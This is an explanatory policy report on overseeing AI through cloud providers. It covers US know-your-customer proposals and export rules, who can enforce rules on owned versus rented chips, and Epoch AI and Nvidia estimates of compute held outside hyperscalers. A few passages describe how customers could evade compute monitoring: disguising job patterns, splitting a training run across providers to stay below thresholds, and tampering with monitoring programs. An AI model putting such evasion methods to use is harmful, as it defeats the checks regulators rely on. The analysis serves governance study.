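# AI compute owned outside the major cloud providers, and what it means for oversight through those providers

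## What oversight through cloud providers is and what it assumes

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Many developers rent it from cloud companies instead of buying the chips, and researchers, US officials and at least one large cloud company, Microsoft, have proposed overseeing AI through these companies. Under this provider-based oversight, a cloud company would have to identify its customers, record how much compute they use, check the biggest jobs against the applicable rules, and cut off customers who break them. The approach borrows from banking, where anti-money-laundering law requires banks to identify their clients and look into suspicious transfers, and from aviation, where airlines check passengers' identities and sometimes have to refuse them boarding.

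### Chips, clusters and clouds

An AI chip, or accelerator, performs many simple multiplications and additions in parallel, which is most of the work in training or running a neural network. Analysts usually measure other chips in "H100-equivalents", based on the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Several accelerators sit in one server, or node, and fast network links join nodes into a cluster so that thousands of chips can work on a single job. A data center is the building that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling. Training, in which a model learns from a large dataset, puts the heaviest demand on any one cluster, while running the finished model for users (inference) is easier to spread over many machines.

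A cloud service lets customers use such machines over a network for a fee. Most proposals for oversight concern infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents servers and runs its own software on them. The proposals mostly do not cover customers who pay only to use a finished model, such as a chatbot.

Hyperscalers are the largest data-center companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. (Some lists add Apple and the Chinese firms Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.) Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda are newer, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. An owner-operator owns and runs the chips it uses, so no cloud company is involved. These categories can overlap. Meta is a hyperscaler, but it is also an owner-operator because it keeps most of its compute for its own use.

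### Why regulators look to compute

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is a better target for regulation than the other inputs to AI because large clusters are hard to hide, owners can withhold chips from particular users, inspectors can count the chips, and very few companies make the leading ones. A trained model, by contrast, is a set of files that anyone who has them can copy for almost nothing.

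Leading models also need so much compute that few organisations can pay to train them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites a 55-million-fold growth in training compute since 2010. A rule with a high compute threshold therefore leaves nearly all cloud customers unaffected. The threshold would need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute.

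Egan and Heim also explain why rented chips are easier to police than sold ones. Once a seller has shipped a chip abroad, nobody can recall it or control its use, and a buyer can pool many small purchases into one large cluster. A cloud provider can end a customer's access to rented chips and measure how much each customer uses. Egan and Heim therefore advised against a blanket ban on Chinese customers in American clouds. Under such a ban, US firms would lose business while those customers built up domestic capacity or found access elsewhere.

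### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues divide the provider's work into four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

The provider acts as a securer by protecting the models and data that customers keep on its machines. It guards the building, keeps firmware up to date, runs firewalls and isolates customers from one another. It can see who enters the premises and what crosses its network. Customers remain responsible for training their staff and for access rules inside their systems. Heim and colleagues judge this arrangement good enough against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

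Record keeping takes little new effort because cloud companies already store names, payment details, the hardware each customer ordered and the hours it ran, largely for billing. Most of these records could stay with the provider until a warrant or a regulator's request required their release, and a law might require automatic reports only for rare events such as a very large training run. After an accident or a crime, investigators could use the same records to work out whose model was responsible.

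Verification means checking what a customer has declared, and it is the first step that poses technical difficulties. Checking identity looks feasible for the few customers who rent the most compute. But customers can fake much of what they enter at sign-up, so Heim and colleagues suggest copying the "enhanced due diligence" of banks, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on who ultimately owns a client.

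Measuring a customer's use is easier. The provider multiplies four numbers that it already has or can estimate:

*compute used = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × time × average utilisation*

Suppose a customer runs 20,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. At 16-bit precision, which halves the 8-bit speed given above, the total is about 5 × 10^25 operations. That is half of 10^26, the reporting threshold the US government set for training runs in 2023. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10^26 in 90 days at the same utilisation would take around 60,000 H100s, but the formula gives nearer 38,000, so their figure looks high. The customer's total is only an upper limit on the size of any one job, since the customer may have run dozens of small ones.

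A provider has to infer what kind of job was running from patterns in chip use and network traffic. In 2024 a frontier training run would typically have kept tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular traffic between nodes and little traffic to the outside Internet. Classifiers trained on a public MIT dataset of more than 3,000 jobs sorted AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. The method would probably be less accurate in practice, because in most work of this kind the researchers ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator. A customer can also disguise a job by altering its pattern, which usually slows it down, or split one training run among several providers so that each sees an amount below the threshold. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers share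 information and monitor the rate of use as well as the total, and they list robustness to deliberate disguise among the unsolved problems.

A cloud provider normally cannot tell what a job is for. By design, it cannot inspect a customer's code or data, so it does not know which dataset went into a model, which model is answering users, or whether anyone ran a required safety test. Trusted execution environments might eventually help. These are sealed areas of a processor that can certify selected facts about a computation while keeping the rest secret, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated them for this use.

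| What the provider might look at | Does it hold this already? | What it reveals | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Who the customer claims to be | Often |
| Chips ordered and hours used | Yes | An upper limit on compute | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes | Whether a job resembles large-scale training | Partly, usually at a cost in speed |
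| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Type and size of job, more exactly | Partly, usually at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, model settings | No | What the model is and what it may be for | Hidden by default |

The last role, enforcement, is technically the simplest for whole accounts, because providers control the machines and already suspend customers. Blocking one model while leaving the rest of an account running would be harder, because providers can't see the customer's code. When Heim and colleagues wrote, the larger gap was legal, because no explicit US authority required a provider to stop even a foreign customer from training a frontier model that somebody might later misuse.

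### The American attempt to make it law

The US effort began as a response to foreign hackers, who were renting US servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could identify them. On 19 January 2021, Executive Order 13984 directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) companies to verify their foreign customers. The department first asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21 replies. Egan and Heim observed in 2023 that American cloud companies still had no obligation to verify who was renting their AI chips.

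Egan and Heim proposed to fill that space with a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for AI, which would require providers to establish who their customers are and who is behind them. Under their proposal, the government would set a threshold in total operations and revise it periodically. Providers would have clear duties to keep records and report customers who match high-risk profiles. The government would also build the staff and expertise inside the Commerce Department to run the scheme, and persuade other countries to take part, since customers could otherwise move to a country with laxer rules. Egan and Heim also wanted export rules to bar companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, from renting compute above the threshold.

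Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, adopted part of the idea by adding AI training to the older project on hacking. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, covered both in one proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposed rule drew on both this order and the earlier one on hacking, which mattered later because the two orders were treated differently.

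The duty to identify foreign customers came from the 2021 order, which also gave the Secretary of Commerce a power to restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreigners, or for a whole country from which many people misuse American servers. A provider with a good enough programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks. The 2023 order added duties to report any foreign customer's training of a large model that could assist cyberattacks, and to make foreign resellers check identities too.

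This was broader than what Egan and Heim had asked for, since the identity checks would cover foreign customers of every size, but it was narrower in leaving out American customers and any non-American cloud company that doesn't resell an American service. A company that trains models on its own chips has no cloud account, so there would have been no customer identity to verify.

The proposal drew 522 comments, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Some warned that honest developers would move to foreign clouds to avoid the identity checks. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported the industry's complaint that the checks would be expensive and that skilled attackers would get past them with fake identities. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the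 checks but advised the Bureau to delay requiring reports on AI training until allied countries had agreed to similar rules. The complaint about expense has less force against a scheme limited to the largest customers, but the concern about customers moving abroad still applies.

A separate proposal that September, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have made companies report every quarter on their own large training runs and clusters. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the thresholds as more than 10^26 operations for a model and at least 10^20 operations per second, with fast networking, for a cluster. The proposal would have applied directly to the owner of a big cluster, whether or not the owner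 rented it to anyone.

On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training-run reports and the reseller checks and the principal basis for the September proposal. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that the proposal also drew on the Defense Production Act, a statute that remains in place. The checks on foreign customers rest on the 2021 order and on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which the president extended in March 2026 to 1 April 2027 (PRIA, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026). The Commerce Department therefore appears free to finish that half of the rule, but as far as public trackers show, it has not. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, lists the rule as not enacted, and Digital Policy Alert's *User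 Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no event after the comment period closed on 29 April 2024.

Congress has been working from the same starting point. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (IANS, 2026) reports that a bipartisan bill of June 2026 would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. The bill would make little sense if providers already had to file such reports.

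One binding rule came in November 2026, through export control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for supplying advanced chips when the supplier knows a data center will use them to provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held that renting out computing power fell outside the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

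People often discuss provider-based oversight as though it already existed. In US federal law, at the start of December 2026, the position was this:

| Duty | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Answer warrants, obey sanctions, report child sexual abuse material | General law | Binding |
| Hold a licence before supplying chips for large-scale use by companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries | Export rule of November 2026 | Binding |
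| Verify the identity of foreign customers | 2021 order, January 2024 proposal | Proposed only |
| Make foreign resellers verify their customers | 2023 order, January 2024 proposal | Proposed only; order revoked |
| Report foreign customers' large training runs | 2023 order, January 2024 proposal | Proposed only; order revoked |
| Report one's own large clusters and training runs | 2023 order, September 2024 proposal | Proposed only; order revoked |
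| Report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries | Cloud Security Act | Bill; reports would be voluntary |
| Verify American customers who rent at frontier scale | Heim and colleagues | Researchers' proposal |

A provider may well check its customers carefully for commercial reasons or because of the new export rule, but it has no general federal duty to find out who is training a large model on its chips.

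### The argument from missing providers

Even if the United States finished all of this, the scheme would still depend on someone standing between the chips and the person using them. Heim and colleagues define "compute provider" widely enough to include companies that use their chips only in-house, so that a developer could not avoid the rules by calling its use internal. The definition brings such a company within reach of the law, but the company would then be checking itself. Heim and colleagues write that the incentives to collude on false reports are unusually strong where provider and developer are the same firm or close partners, and they call for outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and possibly operating licences. Those may be good measures, but they are ordinary regulation of the owner, and the government would have to do the inspecting that the scheme had assigned to the provider.

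From this gap comes an argument for on-chip controls, meaning functions in a chip or its firmware that report, limit or license its use, whoever owns it. Its conclusion is that governments should have such controls built into AI chips, and it needs all five of these premises:

1. Provider-based oversight needs an accountable provider: a company separate from the user, in control of the user's access, and within reach of a regulator.
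2. A large and growing share of AI compute has no such provider.
3. That share includes frontier-capable clusters, meaning sets of linked chips large enough to train a leading model within a few months.
4. Other legal tools, such as advance approval of buyers, export rules on remote use and duties on data-center landlords, cannot cover those clusters.
5. On-chip controls can cover them, at a cost in money, security and trust that governments and buyers would accept.

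## Owning, operating, renting and using chips: who could enforce a rule

Chip ownership is only a partial guide to how much compute lacks an accountable provider. One company can own chips that sit in a second company's building, where a third runs the machines, a fourth rents them out and a fifth trains a model on them. One company often has several of these roles, but each role carries different powers, and a law that covers one may not cover the others.

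Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public estimate by a research group, has to simplify these distinctions. It attributes ownership informally, counts rented chips under the cloud company rather than the developer using them, and warns that some of the compute it lists under one company has other part-owners. That suits its purpose of describing who controls the world's AI compute, but the ownership figures don't show whether a company that controls chips could police others or only itself.

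### Five positions

In late 2025, for example, Microsoft signed a contract to rent chips from IREN, a neocloud. Windows Report's *Microsoft Inks $9.7B Deal with IREN* describes how IREN buys the Nvidia chips through Dell for $5.8 billion, partly with money that Microsoft pays in advance, and installs them on its own campus in Childress, Texas. IREN owns the chips, so if Microsoft rents the servers to a customer of its own, it is renting out chips that it has neither bought nor housed.

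The owner of the chips controls where they go next and can sell them, lease them or pledge them to a bank. An owner with no other role sees little beyond the rent, and it can stop a user only by ending the lease, which normally requires a breach. Export law is most effective against owners before delivery. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the licence requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered and applies to every destination outside the United States, so a sale to a Chinese company requires a licence even if the chips are delivered to Finland.

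The company that houses the machines supplies space, power and cooling. It knows how much electricity they use and who enters the building, and it can switch off the power, which stops every job running there. Its contract is with whoever rents the space, and local law on buildings and electricity applies to it wherever the chips came from. Hyperscalers are often tenants too. As of 30 June 2026, Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mainly for data centers, according to BTW Media.

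The operator has day-to-day control of the chips. It maintains the servers, runs the network and replaces failed parts. It can measure load and traffic, and can disconnect one server without affecting the others. It is directly subject to the law of the place where the machines are located. An operator abroad can also be subject to American law under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November export rule. If an overseas data center starts supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies after the chips have arrived, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this binds a company holding the chips even if it took no part in the original sale. Data centers that were already supplying such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule threatens those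 that fail to do so with restrictions on future exports, which deters only operators that want more American chips.

Know-your-customer rules target the company that rents chips out, which holds the billing records and can suspend the account. Export licences can impose similar checks. The Bureau's January 2026 conditions for chips going to China require the recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users and the licence applicant to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places (Federal Register, 2026).

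Only the company running the workload knows what the code does and what it is for. It can stop the job at any time, but it would then be enforcing the rule on itself. Some laws regulate the company directly as a developer. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, whoever owns the chips.

It can be hard to say who is running a finished model. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its cloud for its own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may lack operational control over such compute. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has also received no share of the revenue from this hosting. Microsoft is the company to regulate for those copies of the models, even though OpenAI trained them.

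### Hard cases

In the arrangements below, the five positions are either split among several companies or all held by one. TPUs are Google's own AI chips. A special-purpose company is one that investors set up to hold a particular asset and borrow against it. A company sees use "in outline" if it knows how many chips are in use, for how long, and roughly how heavily.

| Arrangement | Owner | Operator | User | Who can cut off access | Who can see use |
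|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own data centers | Meta | Meta | Meta | Meta | Meta |
| Nebius servers for Microsoft's own teams | Nebius | Nebius | Microsoft | Nebius | Nebius in outline; Microsoft fully |
| Neocloud servers that Microsoft rents on | Neocloud | Neocloud | Microsoft's customer | Microsoft or the neocloud | Both in outline, but only Microsoft knows the customer |
| Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic | Amazon | Amazon in outline; Anthropic fully |
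| Data center held by a joint venture or special-purpose company | The venture, wholly or partly | Usually the technology company | The technology company | The technology company; the venture only through its contract | The technology company |
| Chips pledged to a lender | Borrower | Borrower | Borrower or its customers | Borrower; the lender after a default | Borrower, in outline if customers are the users |
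| TPUs that a developer buys and runs | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| TPUs that Google owns and runs in another firm's building | Google | Google | Google or its customer | Google; the landlord by cutting power | Google, in outline if a customer is the user |
| Bare-metal rental | Provider | Provider for hardware, customer for software | Customer | Provider | Provider in rough outline; customer fully |

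Meta is the clearest case of a hyperscaler that could enforce a rule only on itself. Early in 2026, Epoch AI recorded that Meta had no cloud division. Its chips served its own AI laboratories and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users. Meta also rents from Google and CoreWeave, and on those machines it has an outside provider like any other customer. Meta may soon become a provider too. The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Meta was building a business to sell spare capacity, and Dina (2026), in *Zuckerberg*, reports that the chief executive confirmed the company was exploring the idea. If Meta rented out part of a cluster, that part would have an outside provider, Meta, even though Meta would still own the chips.

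Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft inks $33 billion in deals with neoclouds like Nebius, CoreWeave* reports that Microsoft took Nebius capacity for its own teams building language models and an assistant, and kept its own data centers mainly for paying customers. On Nebius's machines, those teams have a supplier that could identify them and cut them off, which they would not have if they did the same work in a Microsoft data center.

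Microsoft also rents out some neocloud capacity to its own customers, so no single company has all the relevant information. The neocloud can unplug the servers, but its records list Microsoft as the customer. Microsoft knows the real customer and can close the account, but may have to ask the neocloud for readings from the hardware. A duty to identify customers would therefore have to extend through the chain of resale. The November export rule is meant to do this by covering both direct and indirect access.

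Business ties can also affect how a provider enforces a rule against a legally separate user. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus held chips equal to about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and presumes that Anthropic was the only or main user. Amazon owns and runs the machines, so it could enforce a rule there. But Amazon has invested in Anthropic, which is also by far the largest outside customer for Amazon's own chips. Cutting Anthropic off would therefore hurt Amazon, which gives it a reason to be lenient. In 2026 Anthropic also began renting from SpaceX, which might have a reason to be too eager to enforce a rule because its xAI division develops competing models.

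Joint ventures and special-purpose companies mostly change who provides the money. Epoch AI says that outside investors or developers share ownership of some of xAI's data centers and will share ownership of Hyperion, a large data center that Meta is building. The investors want a return, and the technology company wants the machines without paying the full cost. A regulator that treated the title holder as the provider might find a company that has no engineers and regularly learns nothing about the site except whether the rent has been paid. The venture could act as a provider if its contract gave it control over the servers and the staff to exercise that control, so a regulator would have to check the contract as well as who owns the shares.

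Under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on secured lending that American states have adopted, a lender may seize pledged equipment or disable it where it stands, but only after the borrower defaults. The law gives lenders this power to recover debts rather than to enforce AI rules. A government could require loan agreements to treat a breach of AI rules as a default, but the lender would then have to decide whether to shut down the equipment that generates the income to repay the loan.

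Who can enforce a rule on the use of Google's TPUs depends on whether the chips are rented or sold, and on who operates them. TPUs used to be available only through Google's cloud. Google now also sells them as hardware (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*), and some run in Meta's data centers (Tom's Hardware, *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*). In October, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first major cloud besides Google to offer them (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). A cloud provider that rents out TPUs can enforce a rule on its customers, as Google can when it rents them to Anthropic and as Oracle can when it rents them out. If OpenAI buys TPUs and runs them itself, no separate company can enforce a rule, but OpenAI could instead pay another company to operate the chips it buys.

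Google keeps some influence over a buyer after selling it a TPU system. In *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026), the head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian, describes such a system as hardware, system software and compilers (the programs that translate a developer's code for the chip) assembled together. A buyer that relies on Google for new versions of the software has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. But withholding an update would not stop a training run already under way.

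### What a bare-metal provider can see

Bare-metal rental is the hardest case for the term "provider", because the customer installs the operating system and all the software that runs on it. The provider keeps control of the power supply, the network switches and usually a small management processor on each server, which can report temperatures and switch the machine off. It can use these to end the customer's access within minutes. It also knows how many servers the customer has and for how long, how much power they draw, and how much traffic passes between them.

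A cloud provider normally can't see how busy each chip's arithmetic units are, because those readings come from software that the customer controls. The formula providers would use to estimate compute depends on that figure. In the earlier example, a customer running 20,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of peak speed performs about 5 × 10^25 operations. A provider that doesn't know the 34% can only assume full speed, which gives an estimate of about 1.5 × 10^26. The customer's actual total is about half the 10^26 reporting threshold, but the provider would have to report it as possibly over. Power readings would reveal idle servers, but they wouldn't show how busy the arithmetic units are, since a chip can draw close to full power while it spends much of its time moving data.

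The provider could ask the customer to run a monitoring program, and a contract or law could require this for very large rentals. A determined customer might tamper with the program, so the provider would want to check its reports against the power and traffic readings.

Cloud companies may also see less of what customers do on ordinary rentals. Rijo (2026), in *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers*, reports that Google has announced the TPU 8tx, a chip that isolates data while it is in use and is meant for regulated firms. This helps customers with good reasons for secrecy, such as hospitals, but the cloud company learns less about what the chips are doing. It would still know how many chips each customer had, and for how long.

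### Inside and outside

A use of compute is *inside* provider-based oversight, for a given regulator, if at least one company meets all three of these conditions:

1. It is neither the user nor under common control with the user.
2. It administers the machines, or the user's account on them, so that it can end that user's access and count the chips and hours.
3. The regulator can penalise it if it fails to do so.

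Every other use counts as *outside*. The definition depends on what a law could require a provider to do, so it applies whether or not such a law exists yet.

Bare-metal rental falls within provider oversight because the provider can identify the customer, count the servers and disconnect them. The provider could enforce a rule about who may rent 20,000 chips, but enforcing a rule about what the customer may train on them would depend heavily on the customer's honesty. A landlord that supplies only space and power is not a provider in this sense, and neither is a lender or a special-purpose company that only holds title. Amazon counts as Anthropic's provider because its minority investment does not give it control of Anthropic, though a regulator might reasonably want an outside check on such a close relationship.

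Compute is within reach of oversight through cloud providers when a company separate from the user can refuse the job or cut the user off, whether or not that company is a hyperscaler. When Google DeepMind trains a model on Google's chips, no separate company could refuse the job, even though Google is one of the world's largest cloud companies. If Google rented the same chips to Anthropic, Google could refuse. When OpenAI rents from CoreWeave, a neocloud owns the chips and can cut OpenAI off.

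The hyperscalers' share of the world's chips could be higher or lower than the share that oversight through cloud providers would reach. Calculating the second share from the first would require subtracting the chips hyperscalers use themselves and adding those that other owners rent out. The subtraction is difficult because hyperscalers divide their chips between cloud customers, their own AI laboratories and their other products, and Epoch AI calls it "quite unclear" which of these uses takes the most.

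## How much compute lies outside the hyperscalers

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, leaving 29% for everyone else. In the three months to late October 2026, however, buyers outside Nvidia's "Hyperscale" category accounted for 44% of its data-center revenue. Both figures can be right, because the first covers every major make of AI chip that companies had bought by the end of 2025, while the second covers one chipmaker's sales in a single quarter. Neither figure measures how much compute lacks an outside provider.

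### The chips that companies already own

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so the 29% outside the hyperscalers is about 5.8 million. The outside share fell from 37% in the first quarter of 2024 to 29% at the end of 2025, but the amount grew quickly because the world's stock tripled in 2025. Even if the outside share had still been 37% at the end of 2024, the amount would have more than doubled over the following year, from about 2.5 million H100-equivalents to 5.8 million.

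These percentages are less precise than they look. Epoch AI's newsletter describes the same finding as a rise from about 60% to "about two-thirds", and both figures are a few points lower than those given here.

Hyperscalers rarely publish how many chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers indirectly. It first estimates the total number of chips of each type, mainly from the makers' revenue and average prices. It then divides Nvidia's chips among owners, which is the hardest step. For most quarters of 2025, Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" made up about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI takes that phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Adding Meta brings the five companies' share to between 55% and 60%.

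Epoch AI splits this total among the companies using financial analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data-center products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, and Microsoft presumably buys little else from Nvidia, so its share of data-center revenue comes to about 21%. The analysts' figures mostly date from 2024 or early 2025, so Epoch AI checks them against the companies' later capital spending. It raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-center output from 11% to about 13% for 2025, because at 11%, Nvidia purchases would have made up a shrinking fraction of Meta's capital spending while Meta was rapidly building AI data centers.

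Assigning the other chips to owners takes less guesswork. Epoch AI assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. It assigns most of AMD's chips to Meta and Microsoft, on weaker evidence. For a few owners, it can start from data center capacity. CoreWeave reports how many megawatts it has in operation. Dividing that figure by the server power drawn per chip gives about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including chips waiting for installation. At typical rental prices, the chips in operation would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

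Finally, Epoch AI runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation) and reports the median, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as margins of error. The margins for single companies are a poor guide to the error in the 71%, because much of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total. A mistake there raises or lowers every buyer's count together, so it has less effect on shares than a mistake about the hyperscalers' part of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia makes up roughly 70% of total compute, so an error of five percentage points in that part would shift the 71% by three or four points.

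The unit also adds some error, since two chips with the same peak speed can perform quite differently on real work. This affects the estimate of the hyperscalers' share because so much of their compute is in chips they designed themselves.

### What the other 29% contains

Epoch AI can identify the owners of only part of the compute outside the hyperscalers. Besides CoreWeave, they include xAI, which had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Customers in mainland China had legally bought Nvidia chips equivalent to about 400,000 H100s since 2022, and they also hold essentially all of Huawei's output. Roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute lies outside the hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and China, in a category called "Other" for which no full breakdown exists.

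Neoclouds may own most of this remainder. The rest belongs to enterprises and AI companies that buy their own machines, and to scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories. Sovereign AI, Nvidia's term for compute that non-US governments support for national ends, made up about 15% of the company's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI. This category overlaps with the others, because companies own most of these projects and some of those companies are neoclouds.

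Some of the "Other" chips were smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents there in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. Smuggling doesn't change the 29%, because Nvidia had already sold these chips to somebody other than a hyperscaler. But smuggled chips could make up anywhere from a twentieth to more than a quarter of the compute outside the hyperscalers. They are the hardest part of the total for an American regulator to oversee, because their real owners are hidden as well as out of reach.

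### What Nvidia is selling now

Epoch AI's 71% figure only includes data up to December 2025, because the early 2026 figures weren't final when Epoch calculated it. Nvidia's accounts cover later months, and since the first quarter of its 2027 fiscal year (February to April 2026), the company has split its data-center revenue into two categories. "Hyperscale" covers what Nvidia calls "the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies". "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise" covers everything else, including neoclouds, sovereign projects and ordinary companies.

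The table shows the share of Nvidia's revenue from outside its Hyperscale category, calculated from the company's quarterly figures. For the last quarter, the total of $107.6 billion comes from Nvidia's results announcement, and the split comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which summarises Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. The final column shows the share before Nvidia moved one company from one category to the other.

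| Nvidia fiscal quarter | Approximate months | Data-center revenue, $bn | From outside Hyperscale, $bn | Outside share | Outside share before the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | Feb–Apr 2024 | 22.6 | 11.6 | 52% | 53% |
| Q2 2025 | May–Jul 2024 | 26.3 | 12.9 | 49% | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | Aug–Oct 2024 | 30.8 | 15.1 | 49% | 56% |
| Q4 2025 | Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | 35.6 | 15.6 | 44% | 46% |
| Q1 2026 | Feb–Apr 2025 | 39.1 | 16.9 | 43% | 55% |
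| Q2 2026 | May–Jul 2025 | 41.1 | 16.9 | 41% | 42% |
| Q3 2026 | Aug–Oct 2025 | 51.2 | 16.1 | 31% | 41% |
| Q4 2026 | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 62.3 | 20.1 | 32% | 46% |
| Q1 2027 | Feb–Apr 2026 | 75.2 | 32.2 | 43% | 50% |
| Q2 2027 | May–Jul 2026 | 89.0 | 40.3 | 45% | n/a |
| Q3 2027 | Aug–Oct 2026 | 107.6 | 47.5 | 44% | n/a |

The share of AI compute owned outside the hyperscalers fell from 52% in early 2024 to 31% in autumn 2025, then rose to about 44%. Whether the overall trend is a decline or a rise therefore depends on the starting date. The share has hardly changed over the last three quarters.

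The dip occurred because the hyperscalers' quarterly purchases rose from $20 billion to $35 billion between late 2024 and late 2025, while outside buyers' spending stayed between $15 billion and $17 billion. In 2026 the outside buyers caught up. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia's hyperscale revenue doubled again*, pointed out in August that Nvidia's accelerating growth came entirely from the half of the business that most people were not watching. By October, revenue from outside Hyperscale was up 195% on the year, against 71% for Hyperscale. That comparison makes the outside buyers' growth look stronger because the quarter a year earlier was their weakest for some time. Compared with the previous quarter, Hyperscale grew faster, by 23% against 18%.

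In August, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that buyers outside the hyperscalers "will represent roughly half" of the company's data-center business (Estrada 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). Their share was 45% in the quarter she was presenting, and under the current classification it has not reached half in any quarter since early 2024.

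A share of revenue also differs slightly from a share of chips. About a fifth of Nvidia's data-center revenue in early 2026 came from networking equipment, and hyperscalers get a discount, which Epoch AI takes to be 5% to 10%. If outsiders pay full price and account for 44% of the revenue, they receive between 41% and 43% of the chips, assuming that both groups buy the same mix of products.

### How one company changed the trend

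In the second quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia moved an unnamed company into its Hyperscale category "due to a change in their business model" and recalculated the earlier quarters to match. The difference between the old and new tables shows how much that company had been spending.

For February to April 2026, the older table shows $37.4 billion of revenue from outside Hyperscale, and the newer one shows $32.2 billion. The $5.2 billion difference is the company's purchases, and moving them into Hyperscale cut the outside share from 50% to 43%. The effect was larger in the previous quarter, when the company spent $8.4 billion and the move cut the share from 46% to 32%. Over the nine quarters that appear in both tables, its purchases came to about $29 billion, or 8% of Nvidia's total data-center revenue.

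Both versions show the fall and recovery, with the low point in the same quarter, but the older table has a much shallower dip, to 41%, and a jump to 60% in mid-2024 that the newer one lacks. The revision did not change who owned the chips or what power regulators had over them. But a claim that half of Nvidia's data-center sales went to buyers other than the hyperscalers would have been correct in May 2026 and wrong in August, for the same quarter.

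The move could also affect the stock estimate. Epoch AI calibrated its model to Nvidia's earlier statements and set the five hyperscalers' share of data-center revenue at 53% for the quarter ending in January 2026. Hyperscale's share for that quarter is 54% in Nvidia's older table and 68% in the newer one. If the company that moved is not one of the five, the 53% does not need to change, because Nvidia's category is wider than Epoch AI's list. If it is one of them, the estimate for that quarter is too low.

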